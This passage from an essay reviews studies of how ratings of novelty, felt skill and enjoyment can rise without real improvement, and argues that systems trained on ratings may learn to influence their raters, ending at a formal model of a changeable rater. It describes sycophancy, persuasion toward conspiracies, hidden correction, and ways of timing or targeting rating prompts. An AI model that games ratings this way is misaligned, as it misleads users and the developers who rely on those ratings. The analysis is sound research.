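In a follow-up study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out a randomly assigned idea, 24 from the AI and 19 from people. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. New reviewers, who again didn't know where the ideas came from, rated the results. The average novelty score of the AI ideas fell from 5.78 to 4.73, while that of the human ideas barely moved, from 4.91 to 4.90. The difference between those two changes was statistically significant, but the human ideas' small lead after execution was not.

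The proposed methods were the same in both rounds, because the researchers allowed changes only to experimental details such as datasets. But in the second round reviewers could see whether a method worked, and the AI ideas' effectiveness scores fell from 6.00 to 4.13, a larger drop than for novelty. Some reviewers may have lowered an idea's novelty score because its results disappointed them. If so, some reviewers in the first round probably made the opposite error and gave ideas credit for novelty because they sounded promising.

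Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, changed the experts' instructions instead. They gave 13 specialists 50 AI-written research documents and told them to presume plagiarism and look for the source. Thirty-six of the documents came from a slightly cheaper version of Si and colleagues' system, and the rest were examples that earlier projects had published. For 12 documents (24%), the specialists found earlier papers that contained all or a large part of the method, and those papers' authors confirmed the match. The figure rises to 18 (36%) if it includes cases where the authors couldn't be reached. The confirmed cases included two of the four AI ideas that Si and colleagues had published as examples.

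Gupta and Pruthi's study shows that a proposal can look original to a competent reader and still have a close, uncredited predecessor. It can't show that AI systems borrow more than people do, because they didn't put any human-written proposals through the same search. Experts who presume copying may also be quick to see it, so the confirmations matter. Si and colleagues' reviewers did sometimes check for earlier work, linking to existing papers as evidence against novelty in 80 of their 298 reviews. A newer project, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), requires its AI judges to search earlier work before they score an idea.

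All these documents came from models that are now well out of date, so they are poor evidence of how inventive current systems are. They are better evidence of how people judge novelty, though the results are mixed. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), online raters judged the novelty of product ideas "relative to other products you have seen", with 20 ratings for each idea. Human ideas averaged 40.6% of the maximum score, against 36.7% for GPT-4, or 36.1% when GPT-4 was given examples. This is the opposite of Si and colleagues' first result. The two studies differed in the field, the raters and the model, and Si and colleagues' system submitted only its top-ranked ideas, so there is no single obvious explanation. It would be unwise to treat "AI ideas seem newer" as a general finding.

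Developers also cannot avoid the problem by asking a language model to do the rating. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) tests several wordings of the question and describes such judgements as unstable.

### Felt novelty as the product

One reasonable reply is that an entertainment company should maximise felt novelty. A playlist, unlike a research proposal, doesn't have to be new to the world. If a listener wants an evening of music that feels new and gets one, it seems pedantic to object that the songs are from 1962, or that she heard one of them years ago and forgot.

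Some people seem to want novelty for its own sake. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) studied people who run AI agents on Moltbook, a social network where the agents write the posts. Users whose agents produced the most novel posts valued novelty more as an end in itself. Two of these users had agents that ranked near the top for novelty relative to their own output, but only slightly above the middle relative to other agents. These two apparently cared more about whether their agent kept changing than whether it was unusual.

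But people can want some novelty without wanting as much as possible. In *User Perception of Differences in Recommender Algorithms*, Ekstrand, Harper and colleagues (2014) asked people to compare lists of films chosen by three common recommendation methods. The more novel a list seemed, the less satisfied people were with it, while variety within a list made them more satisfied. They were judging lists, not films they had just watched. It is hard to be enthusiastic about an unfamiliar title, and they might have loved some of those films. Even so, a service trained to maximise perceived novelty would have moved towards lists that these users liked less.

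The reply is harder to defend when a user is tiring of the product. Suppose a subscriber to a music service rates its novelty at 6 in January and 3 in June. She may have heard everything it offers in the styles she likes. In that case she needs more felt novelty, and the service should find new music. Or she may be worn out by half a year of unfamiliar songs and want something she can sing along to. Then the system will respond to her low rating by sending her even stranger music. Cobot's falling rewards were ambiguous in a similar way.

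Now suppose the service has no new music, and gets her rating back up to 6 by playing her bland songs all week before each rated session. A film director does something similar with a slow first hour before a shock, but nobody calls it cheating because the audience judges the whole film. The subscriber's 6 covers only the rated session, not the dull week she also paid for.

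## Ratings of felt skill and how they can mislead

Suppose the piano learner plays a study of a hundred notes twice and presses nine wrong keys each time. With silent correction on, she hears a hundred right notes and answers 6 to "How skilled did you feel?" When it is off, she hears her nine mistakes and answers 4, although she played equally well both times.

### What the question measures

Her unaided skill in this example is 91 correct notes. Her *assisted performance*, the result that she and the program produce together, is 100. Her felt skill will probably follow the assisted result, because she hears it and has no way of knowing her unaided score.

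Felt skill also differs from the *sense of agency*, the feeling that one caused a result. A beginner who plays a waltz badly still feels that she is the one playing it. Enjoyment is different too, since many people enjoy singing with friends even when they sing badly.

Psychologists usually measure felt skill with several statements instead of one question. A common choice is the perceived competence scale of the Intrinsic Motivation Inventory, which *Relatively Easy Criteria for Success Enhances Motor Learning by Altering Perceived Competence* used with people learning to throw. People rate from 1 to 7 how true each statement is, such as that they are good at the activity or satisfied with how they did. The score is the average rating, with the one negative statement reversed so that a 2 counts as a 6. None of the statements is about how well people would do without help. One is about how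 well they did compared with others, so their score can rise if they compare themselves with weaker players.

Felt skill is closely related to *self-efficacy*, which *Modeling of the effects of pseudo-success experience through difficulty adjustment on self-efficacy* (Inamura, Takahashi and Nagata, 2023) describes as confidence that one can perform an action in the future. Unlike the report "I felt skilled tonight", self-efficacy is a prediction, so it can turn out wrong. If the learner is sure that she can play the study at Friday's recital, the recital will show whether she was right.

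### How a program can raise the rating

Say the learner moves on to a harder piece. On her own, at full speed, she gets 80 of its 100 notes right, and she answers 4. The program could get a 6 from her in any of these ways (the numbers are invented):

| What the program does | Right notes she hears | Right notes she can play unaided at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches her a better fingering | 90 | 90 |
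| Slows the piece down | 90 | 80 |
| Silently corrects half her wrong notes | 90 | 80 |
| Tells her that she has a rare gift | 80 | 80 |
| Compares her with first-week beginners | 80 | 80 |

Training on her answers rewards all five equally, so the policy will drift towards whichever gets a 6 most reliably. Teaching is at a disadvantage because advice on fingering has to suit her hands and the piece, and she may play worse for a few days while she gets used to it. Praise works immediately on any piece.

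The second row makes slow practice look worse than it is, and piano teachers recommend slow practice for good reason. The University of Tokyo describes a virtual-reality trainer for kendama, a Japanese toy in which the player catches a ball on a cup or spike. The ball moves slowly at first and gradually speeds up. Of 1,128 people who tried it, 1,087 mastered a trick they had never managed before. Some of them might have learned it with an ordinary kendama, and the university says only that its comparison suggests the slowdown may help. But the program didn't leave most of them stuck at the slow speed. So we can't tell from a rating of 6 after an easier exercise whether the exercise prepared the user for the hard version or replaced it.

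### Games that adjust to the player

Many video games get easier when a player struggles and harder when she does well. Designers call this dynamic difficulty adjustment. Constant and Levieux (2019), in *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment Impact on Players' Confidence*, tested how it affects players' judgement of their own chances. They built three games, based on logic, movement and perception, and had players bet on their own success. The difficulty was either random or adapted to the player. A player who bets as though she will win 80% of the time but wins only 50% is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

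Adaptive difficulty could make players highly overconfident. Constant and Levieux suggest that this overconfidence may be partly why adaptive games are pleasant to play.

One possible explanation is that adaptation makes a player's win rate a poor guide to her skill. In a game of fixed difficulty, a player who used to win three rounds in ten and now wins seven has evidently improved. A game that adapts to keep her winning five in ten will do so whether she is improving or getting worse, so unless she can see the difficulty setting, she can learn very little from her wins. People also tend to credit their successes to ability and blame their failures on bad luck, so an even mixture of wins and losses may well leave her thinking she is better than average.

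Adaptation can't be the only cause of overconfidence, though. *From Objective to Subjective Difficulty Evaluation in Video Games* (Constant, Levieux and colleagues, 2017) reports an earlier experiment with the same betting method, in which players strongly underestimated high levels of difficulty. The size of the error didn't depend on their gender, gaming habits, appetite for risk or general self-efficacy.

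In *Adaptation in Digital Games* (Denisova and Cairns, 2015), 42 participants played a shooting game and tried to score 300 points in 90 seconds. For 22 of them, the on-screen timer secretly ran slower when they were doing badly and faster when they were doing well, and none of these players reported noticing. Their "90-second" games could last anywhere from 72 to 108 seconds.

Players with the adjusted clock averaged 121 on a questionnaire about immersion, against 113.5 for the other group. They also felt more in control, although the game had taken some control away from them. Both groups felt about equally challenged. The average game scores, 391.5 and 341.9, did not differ significantly, but scores with the adjusted clock were much closer together, mostly because fewer players fell far short of 300. Until the researchers explained the trick at the end, a player who had taken 108 seconds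 to reach the target would have believed she had done it in 90.

Nine good players got a shorter game, which put them at a disadvantage, yet they were about as immersed as the ten players who got extra time. This suggests that the help itself wasn't what people liked, although nineteen players are too few to be sure. Each person also played only one short game, and no one was asked how skilled they felt.

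A larger study found no benefit to players' experience from adapting a game's difficulty to their performance. In *Performance-Based Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment and Player Experience in a 2D Digital Game*, Robb and Zhang (2022) had 221 people play a game online for 15 minutes, catching stars while avoiding meteors. The meteors' speed stayed constant, increased with each level, or adapted to the player.

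| Version | Median score per level | Median enjoyment (1–7) | Median flow (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 5.05 | 6 | 4.95 |
| Constant speed | 4.61 | 6 | 5.3 |
| Steadily faster | 3.74 | 5 | 4.9 |

The adaptive group scored significantly higher than the other two, but the groups did not differ significantly in enjoyment or in *flow*, the state of being completely absorbed in an activity that matches one's ability.

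The higher scores that Robb and Zhang describe as better performance show only better assisted performance, because the meteors slowed down whenever a player missed a star or got hit. To find out whether adaptation had made anyone more skilled, Robb and Zhang would have needed a final round at the same speed for everyone.

The two results are compatible, since immersion, enjoyment and flow are different and so were the games. But they make it hard to predict what an adaptive system would learn from ratings. Robb and Zhang also describe a Spanish-language game in which adaptive difficulty improved learning but not motivation. If a developer had trained that game on motivation ratings alone, the training would not have favored adaptive difficulty, even though it helped people learn more.

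### Feeling responsible for someone else's movement

Hidden correction raises felt skill only if the learner believes that the clean notes are hers. People can make this mistake even about their own hands. *Virtual Co-Embodiment* (Fribourg, Ogawa and colleagues, 2020) describes a classic experiment in which people drew straight lines towards a point. After a few attempts, the experimenter secretly put in a mirror that showed them another person's hand, which they took for their own. When that hand began to curve away, they steered their own hand in the opposite direction to correct it.

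The psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed that people feel they caused something when they intended it beforehand, the result matches their intention, and they see no more likely cause. Silent correction meets all three conditions when the learner's finger slips. She means to play F sharp, immediately hears F sharp, and doesn't know that the program can change notes. The correction would work less well if she had misread the score, because she would mean to play F but hear F sharp, and might start to wonder whether something was wrong with the piano.

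Fribourg and colleagues measured how far people's feeling of control can differ from their actual control. They put 24 men into virtual reality in pairs, and each pair shared one virtual body. The computer placed the body's right hand at a weighted average of the positions of the two men's real hands, which gave each man 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the control. The men reached for one of four balls. Sometimes each man chose a ball for himself, and sometimes the computer highlighted one for both. After every reach, each man rated how much he had felt in control, from 1 to 7.

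According to the lines that the researchers fitted to these ratings, a man with no control would answer about 1.8 when each chose his own ball and 2.9 when both were reaching for the same one. A man with full control would answer between 6.6 and 6.9 whatever the task. So people did feel some control over movements that weren't theirs, especially when the hand went where they wanted, but most of them could tell roughly how much control they had. They also knew from the start that they were sharing a body. The piano learner has no such warning, and the program's target notes are always the ones she wants to play, so she may be considerably easier to fool.

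The sense of agency can even go up when a machine does part of the work. In *The Role of Variability in Human–Machine Interaction Experience* (Kille, Hagemann and colleagues, 2026), 41 people used a robotic arm to move a point between targets, both without help and with two kinds of assistance. They were told the names of the three conditions (Modes A, B and C) but not what each one did. With help, the average error at the target fell from 2.35 centimetres to less than 0.7. Self-efficacy rose from 5.0 to about 6 on a 7-point scale, and the sense of agency rose from 4.8 to about 5.4.

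Kille and colleagues think success explains most of this, because the movement ended where people intended and so felt like theirs. One of the two kinds of assistance left people freer to choose their path. They found it easier to use, but it made no significant difference to self-efficacy or agency.

The higher self-efficacy ratings may have been accurate. People answered the questions after each mode, and in the assisted modes they could do the task better. Someone who took "I can do this" to mean "I can do this with this machine" gave a correct answer. The rating becomes misleading when a developer, or the person herself, takes it as a measure of what she could do alone, which the study didn't test.

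Hidden help can also make people suspicious. In *What Holds Back Brain-Computer Interfaces?* (Hougaard, Dalgaard and colleagues, 2026), ten people with cerebral palsy controlled games by trying to move a wrist while a cap recorded their brain activity. The equipment detected only about a third of their attempts. In one game, a successful attempt made a kiwi jump over an obstacle, and the program sometimes added a fake success that looked exactly like a real one.

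In that game, most participants preferred the version with 15% hidden help, and the version without help was the least popular. One said that it was nicer not to know about the help. Others became unsure whether the jumps were their own doing, and one suspected the researchers of switching off the controls. Seven of the ten preferred a second game, about fishing, where all the help was visible, though that game was also more varied. False successes also make it harder for people to learn to control such a device, because the feedback is wrong.

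### Arranged success

Some researchers create such successes deliberately, to make people more confident. Inamura and colleagues had 24 people play virtual kendama at adjusted levels of difficulty to give them "pseudo-success". The researchers hope robots in hospitals and care homes could use the same method to build the confidence of the people they assist.

Later work from Inamura's group varied rewards, difficulty and the order of people's experiences. *Rewiring Perceived Doability in VR* (Butaslac, Deja and colleagues, 2026) summarises this work as finding that self-efficacy depended more on the success people remembered and expected than on how they had actually done. It also cites a study in which people felt more competent when the bending of their virtual bodies was moderately exaggerated. If confidence works this way, a program can raise it by choosing which attempts go well and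 which ones people remember, without improving anyone's skill at the task.

However, apparent success can raise ratings only so much. *Variants of active assist robotic therapy* describes finger training for people recovering from a stroke. For one group, the computer changed only the movement on the screen. This kept their success in the game near the target of 80%, and even people with quite limited hand function succeeded at least 70% of the time. This group rated their motivation positively, but significantly lower than the group whose fingers received physical help. Perhaps they could feel that their real fingers had moved less than the fingers on the screen.

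### Learning that feels like struggling

Felt skill can also be too low, and this causes trouble for a system trained on it, because the system may abandon good teaching.

In *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching*, Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2025) taught novices to drive a simulated race track. Everyone first drove some laps with help. For most of them, the computer supplied 80% of the steering, throttle and braking. The researchers then randomly assigned 30 of the 50 participants to practise for five minutes, either alone or with targeted coaching. The coaching left each driver in full control of the skill she most needed to practise and helped with the rest. Afterwards, everyone drove without help.

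| Average change from first to last unaided laps | Practice alone | Targeted coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Lap time | 11 seconds faster | 29 seconds faster |
| Times crossing a lane line or leaving the track | 3.4 fewer | 33.5 fewer |

Participants rated the coaching as significantly more challenging than the strong assistance, but not significantly more helpful. The study can't show whether they failed to recognise which one taught more, because the researchers never tested how much people learned from the strong assistance. They compared the coaching's effect on driving with that of solitary practice, and its ratings with those of the strong assistance. One driver's comment does suggest that people can misjudge their own improvement. This driver had a lot of difficulty during the coaching and didn't feel any better at driving, but noticed improved steering in the laps that followed.

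*Training for Open-Ended Drilling through a Virtual Reality Simulation* (2023) found a clearer mismatch between felt and actual skill. People who trained in virtual reality did better on a real drilling task than people who trained conventionally, and they finished it in 22% less time, but they rated their own performance 18% lower. They were also less satisfied with their training, partly because of bugs in the simulation. One was nervous about forgetting small things, perhaps because the training had shown them how many there were. A company that chose between the two courses based on these self-ratings would have picked the less effective one.

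The same thing happens in ordinary classrooms. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning in response to being actively engaged in the classroom* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of teaching physics at Harvard. Some students listened to a polished lecture, while others worked on the same problems in small groups before the instructor explained them. The groups later swapped methods for another topic. Students scored higher on a test after the active classes but felt they had learned more from the lectures. The researchers attribute this to students taking the effort of active learning as a sign that it is going badly, and to fluent lectures making the material seem easy. A tutoring system trained to maximise how much students feel they have learned would therefore tend to lecture, even when active work would teach them more.

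### Working with a chatbot

Chatbots can remove the struggle altogether. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey who were practising mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 scored 48% higher on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% lower in an exam taken without chatbots. A version that gave hints prepared with teachers raised practice scores by 127%, and its users did about as well in the exam as students who had practised without a chatbot.

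The students didn't notice much of this. Those with the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the hints thought they had done better in the exam, although they hadn't. GPT-4 is long out of date, and a newer tutor may well teach better. But it would also make the practice go more smoothly, and the students seem to have judged their learning by how smoothly the practice went.

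People can misjudge their assisted performance as well. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2026) gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the US law-school admission test and let them use ChatGPT. Participants scored about 3 points higher than people in general do without AI, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Those who knew more about AI judged their scores less accurately. The participants knew they had help, so telling the piano learner about the corrections might not be enough for her to judge her playing correctly.

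Flattery can raise people's opinion of themselves even when they haven't done a task. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people had short conversations with chatbots that agreed with them or challenged them, mostly about political topics such as gun control. After talking to a sycophantic chatbot, people were more likely to consider themselves better than average in qualities such as intelligence, although a few minutes of agreement can't have made them more intelligent. They also enjoyed these chatbots more. Training on user feedback can produce sycophancy even if the developer doesn't intend it.

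### Can confidence build skill?

A teacher might reply that inflated confidence is often useful. A beginner who hears nine wrong notes in every piece may give up within a month. If silent correction keeps her playing for two years, she will probably become a far better pianist than if she had quit a program that let her hear her mistakes.

For stretching exercises, Butaslac and colleagues propose showing a person's virtual hand slightly ahead of the real one, so that she reaches a target sooner and feels that the exercise is within her ability. They cite earlier research in which people who believed they could exercise were more likely to keep doing it. Their work is a position paper with a prototype, and they haven't yet tested whether the trick keeps people stretching.

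Some experimental evidence suggests that easier success can improve later skill. In *Relatively Easy Criteria for Success Enhances Motor Learning by Altering Perceived Competence*, 30 students threw soft golf balls at a target with their weaker arm. After a first round, the researchers randomly gave each student either an easy or a difficult standard for what counted as a success. Students with the easy standard felt more competent after practising and threw better the next day.

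The title credits perceived competence with the improvement, which is more than the experiment shows. The easy standard raised both felt competence and later skill, but it may have improved skill in another way, for instance by making the students less tense. Persistence can't be the explanation, because both groups made the same number of practice throws. Students given the easy standard could also still see where each ball landed and adjust the next throw, whereas the piano learner never hears her F, so she doesn't find out that there is anything to fix.

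To show that confidence improves skill through persistence, researchers would have to raise some learners' felt skill without changing their lessons, perhaps with encouragement, and let learners choose how much to practise. Months later, they would test everyone without the program's help, including those who had quit. If they tested only those who stayed, a program could appear effective because it had driven away its weakest learners.

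Suppose the encouraged learners practise five hours a week and get 85 notes right in the test, while the others practise four hours and get 80. That would support the teacher's reply. The researchers could then repeat the experiment with everyone practising four hours. If the difference disappears, the extra practice was responsible. If it remains, encouragement must have helped in some other way, as the easy standard seems to have done for the throwers.

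A learner could also practise less because she thinks she has already mastered a piece, and a program that corrects nearly everything will give her that impression early. Butaslac and colleagues recognise that people could become dependent on the help, and suggest withdrawing it gradually while showing them how their real ability is changing. The piano learner would then hear some of her wrong notes again, and would probably give a lower answer to "How skilled did you feel?" for a while.

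## Expectation, timing and selection effects on ratings

The piano program could also raise its ratings without changing the music. It could show the learner a predicted score before she answers, tell her that an AI has tailored the lesson to her, ask its questions at a better moment, or ask happier learners.

In the studies below, researchers or companies made changes like these themselves. The studies show that such changes can shift ratings, but no system in them learned to do this from its ratings. A policy could learn this only if it controlled the relevant part of the product and varied it enough for the difference in ratings to affect training. For example, a program that always asks for feedback at the end of a session can't learn that asking after a success gets higher ratings.

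### Showing a prediction

Film and music services often show users a prediction of how much they will like something. Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, tested whether these predictions affect users' ratings. Users of MovieLens, a website that recommends films, re-rated films while the site displayed predictions that the researchers had randomly raised, lowered or left alone. The new ratings tended to move in the same direction as the altered predictions. Psychologists call this pull towards a number that a person has just seen *anchoring*.

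In *Explanations and Interface Variations*, a university lecture that covers the study, Sami (2009) puts the consistency of re-ratings at about 60%. Many users evidently had no fixed rating in mind for a film, so a prediction could influence them. Because they had already seen the films, the prediction changed only what they reported, or perhaps how they remembered the film.

Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, tested people who rated something immediately after experiencing it. About 200 people watched the same episode of a little-known television comedy. Most of them also read that a recommender system expected them to give it either 1.5 or 4.5 stars out of 5. The researchers had made up both numbers. These were the average ratings:

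| How the prediction appeared | Prediction of 1.5 | Prediction of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 |
| After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 |
| Before the episode, from a system "in its early stages" | 2.83 | 3.08 |

People who saw no prediction gave an average rating of 3.22. The 0.7-star gap in the top row is about 0.7 standard deviations, a fairly large effect for a single sentence on a screen.

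The prediction affected ratings about as much when it appeared after the episode, when it can only have changed how viewers judged what they had seen. The similar results give little reason to think that a low prediction soured the episode for people who saw it beforehand. The gap in ratings shrank and was no longer statistically significant when the system sounded unreliable, so people didn't simply echo any number they saw.

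In another of the experiments, 61 people rated jokes alongside predictions that the researchers had altered by up to 1.5 stars. Each star of alteration moved the ratings by 0.35 stars on average. Suppose a listener would give a song 3 stars without seeing a prediction, but a service shows her a prediction of 4 and she rates the song about 3.35. The service then records an error of 0.65 stars instead of 1, so its predictions look more accurate than they are. Her rating also becomes data for the next prediction, which is why Sami describes such manipulation as somewhat self-sustaining. The experiments didn't repeat this cycle, so they don't show how far ratings would shift if it continued.

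### Saying that an AI is helping

Researchers have also tried the reverse of hidden assistance, telling people about help that didn't exist.

In *The Placebo Effect in Digital Games*, Denisova and Cairns (2015) had 21 people play the survival game *Don't Starve* twice, for 20 minutes each time. Before one session, the researchers told players that an adaptive AI would adjust the game world to their performance, but the game generated both worlds at random. Players scored the "adaptive" session higher on an immersion questionnaire, by 119.9 to 111.9.

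Some players also thought they saw the AI leaving useful objects where they needed them, and others thought it was sending more monsters. Eleven found the "adaptive" session harder than the other one, and ten found it easier.

People who compare two sessions may guess which one the researchers hope they will prefer. Denisova and Cairns therefore ran a second study in which 40 people played only one session each. The half who were told about the AI, whose adaptation was imaginary, averaged 124.2 for immersion, against 116.0 for the rest. The description accounted for about 14% of the variation in scores. The gap is roughly as large as the one they found with real adaptation, using the secretly adjusted timer, although the games were different.

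It's unclear whether the players' experience changed. Denisova and Cairns suggest that players may have thought harder about the game because they were trying to work out what the AI was doing. If so, the false description made the game more absorbing, and the higher scores were accurate. Players may also have given the answers that seemed to suit an improved game, and a questionnaire can't distinguish between these explanations. Denisova and Cairns also note that the effect may wear off with time, which matters for a program that someone uses every evening.

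In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) compared people's opinions with an objective result. Participants unscrambled letters to make words. The researchers told some that the computer would adjust the difficulty according to their mistakes, and told others that an AI would do so by reading their heart rate and emotions through a webcam. A control group expected no adjustment, and none of the groups received any.

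The first experiment's analysis included 255 people. Those who believed in the mistake-based system rated their performance higher than the control group did, but the effect was small. The webcam story had no significant effect. All three groups solved between 67% and 72% of the puzzles, with no significant differences.

In the second experiment, 75 people did one round with the supposed webcam AI and one without. They expected to solve about three more of the 40 puzzles with it, and afterwards they still rated that round more favourably, although they had solved 61.2% of the puzzles with the "AI" and 60.8% without. The effect on ratings was much larger than in the first experiment, but everyone had compared the two conditions, so some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

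Kosch and colleagues also found that people who expected the most from the AI tended to do relatively better in that round, which they treat as partial support for an effect on performance. The support is weak because the two averages were almost identical. If belief in the AI helped these people, something must have made the others do worse by about the same amount.

People's performance stayed the same while their opinion of it rose. That rise is an error if a developer wants to measure skill, but if the developer only wants to know how skilled people felt, the experiment can't show whether they felt more capable or just gave more generous answers.

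Promising more does not always raise ratings. Kosch and colleagues describe earlier research in which favourable advance reviews raised players' ratings of a game if it lived up to them, but led to harsher ratings if it disappointed. They also mention a study in which social media users were more satisfied when they had settings for prioritising their news feed, even though the settings did nothing. A system trained on ratings might therefore get higher ratings with a modest false claim than with a spectacular one.

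### Asking at a good moment

A rating given after a session depends on what the person remembers of it. In a 1993 experiment, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues had volunteers hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the volunteers did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree, which hurt less but was still unpleasant. When they had to choose one trial to repeat, about two-thirds chose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one plus 30 seconds of milder discomfort.

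The usual explanation is the *peak-end rule*: people judge a past experience largely by its most intense moment and its end, and give little weight to how long it lasted. Here an extra half-minute of discomfort made the experience itself worse, but the volunteers' opinion of it improved.

Suppose the piano learner plays four pieces in an evening, and her felt skill during them is 2, 3, 6 and 3, which averages 3.5. As a crude version of the rule, assume her answer is halfway between the best moment and the latest one.

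| When the program asks | Best moment so far | Latest moment | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the fourth piece | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Right after the third piece | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Moving the question raises the program's rating by 1.5 points. She has played the same pieces equally well up to that point, so only her report has changed. The program could also get a 6 by leaving her best piece until last. That would change the order of the evening, and she might well prefer it, since many pupils like to finish a lesson with something they can play.

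These numbers are invented, and cold water is very different from piano practice. The real gain would depend on how much a recent success affects the learner's view of the whole evening. But a policy that controls when it asks for a rating could find the best moments by trial and error, just as it could learn to correct more notes. It could exploit timing in a similar way by letting a run of dull evenings build up before asking about novelty.

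### Asking contented people

The average rating can also rise when every answer stays the same. Suppose six of ten learners are contented and would answer 6, and four are frustrated and would answer 2, so the average is 4.4. If the program asks only learners who have practised five evenings in a row, and five of the contented learners and one of the frustrated ones qualify, the average becomes (5 × 6 + 2) / 6, or about 5.3.

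Nobody's experience has changed, and nobody has given a dishonest answer. The program has just stopped hearing from most of the people it frustrates.

People also select themselves by deciding whether to rate. *Interface Design to Mitigate Inflation in Recommender Systems* (Shahout, Peisakhovsky and colleagues, 2023) cites research on eBay that found missing ratings to be a sign of poor quality. Suppose two sellers each make 100 sales, and 78 of the first seller's 80 ratings are positive, as are 49 of the second seller's 50. The second seller has a slightly higher share of positive ratings, 98% against 97.5%. Dividing positive ratings by sales instead gives 78% for the first seller and 49% for the second. The eBay research found that dividing by sales gave a stronger signal of a seller's quality, though some buyers surely leave no rating just because they are busy.

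In their own study, Shahout and colleagues looked at Piki, a music-discovery app that plays 30-second clips. Users must choose "dislike", "like" or "super-like" before they can hear the next song, which rules out most self-selection. But the app still decides who hears which song, and this mattered a great deal.

On Piki, a user's rating of a song was more than twice as strongly related to how generously they rated other songs as to how other users rated that song. Even a song's average over a dozen or so ratings depended at least about as much on who had rated it as on what other listeners thought of it. A new song could therefore get a high score because the app happened to play it to generous raters. It's unclear from the data whether these users enjoyed nearly everything or tapped "like" to get to the next clip. Some had a reason to hurry, since Piki offered small payments for ratings.

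Songs also got higher ratings when the app chose them to suit the listener than when it chose them at random. Here the listener's experience probably did improve, because the app had found a song she liked. But a song's overall score rose with the share of its plays that came from personal recommendations, even after the researchers controlled for its score in a separate set of ratings. A developer who treats that score as a measure of the song's quality will overrate songs that the app has mostly played to likely fans.

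### Pressure to be kind

Shahout and colleagues summarise research showing that most sellers and freelancers in online marketplaces receive positive ratings the vast majority of the time, a pattern known as *rating inflation*. This makes it hard to tell good sellers from mediocre ones. On one restaurant platform, inflated ratings also led people to try fewer new restaurants.

Ratings are probably high partly for social reasons. A low score can lose a driver or freelancer work, so a customer who has just had a friendly chat with one may give five stars for a job they thought was mediocre. High averages alone don't prove this, because they could also come from bad sellers leaving the market or unhappy customers staying silent.

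A randomised trial that Shahout and colleagues cite gives better evidence that the reports themselves are too high. An online labour market replaced its numerical scale with a set of mostly positive phrases. Although only the rating format had changed, inflation fell significantly and the ratings became more informative about the freelancers' quality.

A piano learner may find it harder to give the program a 2 if it speaks through a cheerful cartoon teacher who asks "Did I help you today?", even though a low rating wouldn't hurt a freelancer.

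Users sometimes give a positive rating because it is the quickest one to give. In February 2021, Piki began to make users wait 3 seconds before they could rate a clip "dislike", 6 for "like" and 12 for "super-like". Dislikes became more common, and the proportion of users who liked every song fell from about 10% to about 3%. That comparison is between different users in different periods, but Shahout and colleagues also analysed a randomised test of the delay before "like". Users who had to wait 9 seconds to like a clip gave fewer likes than those who waited 3, and more super-likes, presumably because they then had to wait only 3 more seconds to super-like it.

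The longer delay may have affected people's opinions a little, since they heard more of each clip before rating it. A simpler explanation is that the delay changed how much longer people had to wait to give a super-like instead of an ordinary like. If the policy controlled these delays and its reward counted super-likes, it could get more of them by making people wait longer to give an ordinary like.

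## Why maximising ratings rewards influence over the rater

In the experiments on predictions, timing and imaginary AI, people decided how to push the ratings up. The claim that a system would learn to do this by itself rests on four premises:

1. Training makes a behaviour more common if it raises the ratings the system can expect.
2. Some behaviour raises ratings without improving what they were meant to measure.
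3. Some of that behaviour is cheaper than real improvement, or pays off sooner.
4. Training can find it.

If all four are true, a system that trains on ratings for long enough will tend to influence its raters, even if nobody intends it to.

The first premise roughly describes reinforcement learning, but real products usually also train on other signals, which can outweigh the ratings.

There is also plenty of evidence that ratings can rise without improvement. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, add an uncomfortable example. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model, which argued either for or against the theory on the researchers' instructions. It could move people's beliefs substantially in either direction. People who heard the case for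 the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and more collaborative than those who heard the case against it, and they reported more trust in AI. A developer who trained on those ratings would be rewarding the model for misleading people. (GPT-5.2 almost always refused to argue for the theories, so other training can block this route.)

It is less obvious that influence is cheaper than improvement, or that training will find it.

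### A rater who can change

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function that scores each step. The reward function is fixed, which makes sense for chess but not for a person whose tastes and beliefs can change.

Carroll and colleagues therefore define a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, which adds the rater's state, θ. Each θ has its own reward function *R*_θ, and an action can change θ as well as the outside world. If the person judges each step as it happens, the system's total reward is

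*R*_θ₀(step 0) + *R*_θ₁(step 1) + *R*_θ₂(step 2) + …

The system can increase this total by choosing better steps or by moving the person to a θ that gives higher scores.

In this model, a policy influences the person if θ develops differently from how it would if the system did nothing. There is an incentive to influence the person if every policy with the highest total reward does so.

In their conspiracy example, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob rates being shown one at −100. But it turns him into a believer, and he then rates the next one at +100. Doing nothing earns 0. The totals for showing him conspiracy theories at every step depend on the horizon, and also on when Bob gives his verdict:

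| Horizon | Bob judges each step as it happens | Bob judges every step at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −100 | 100 |
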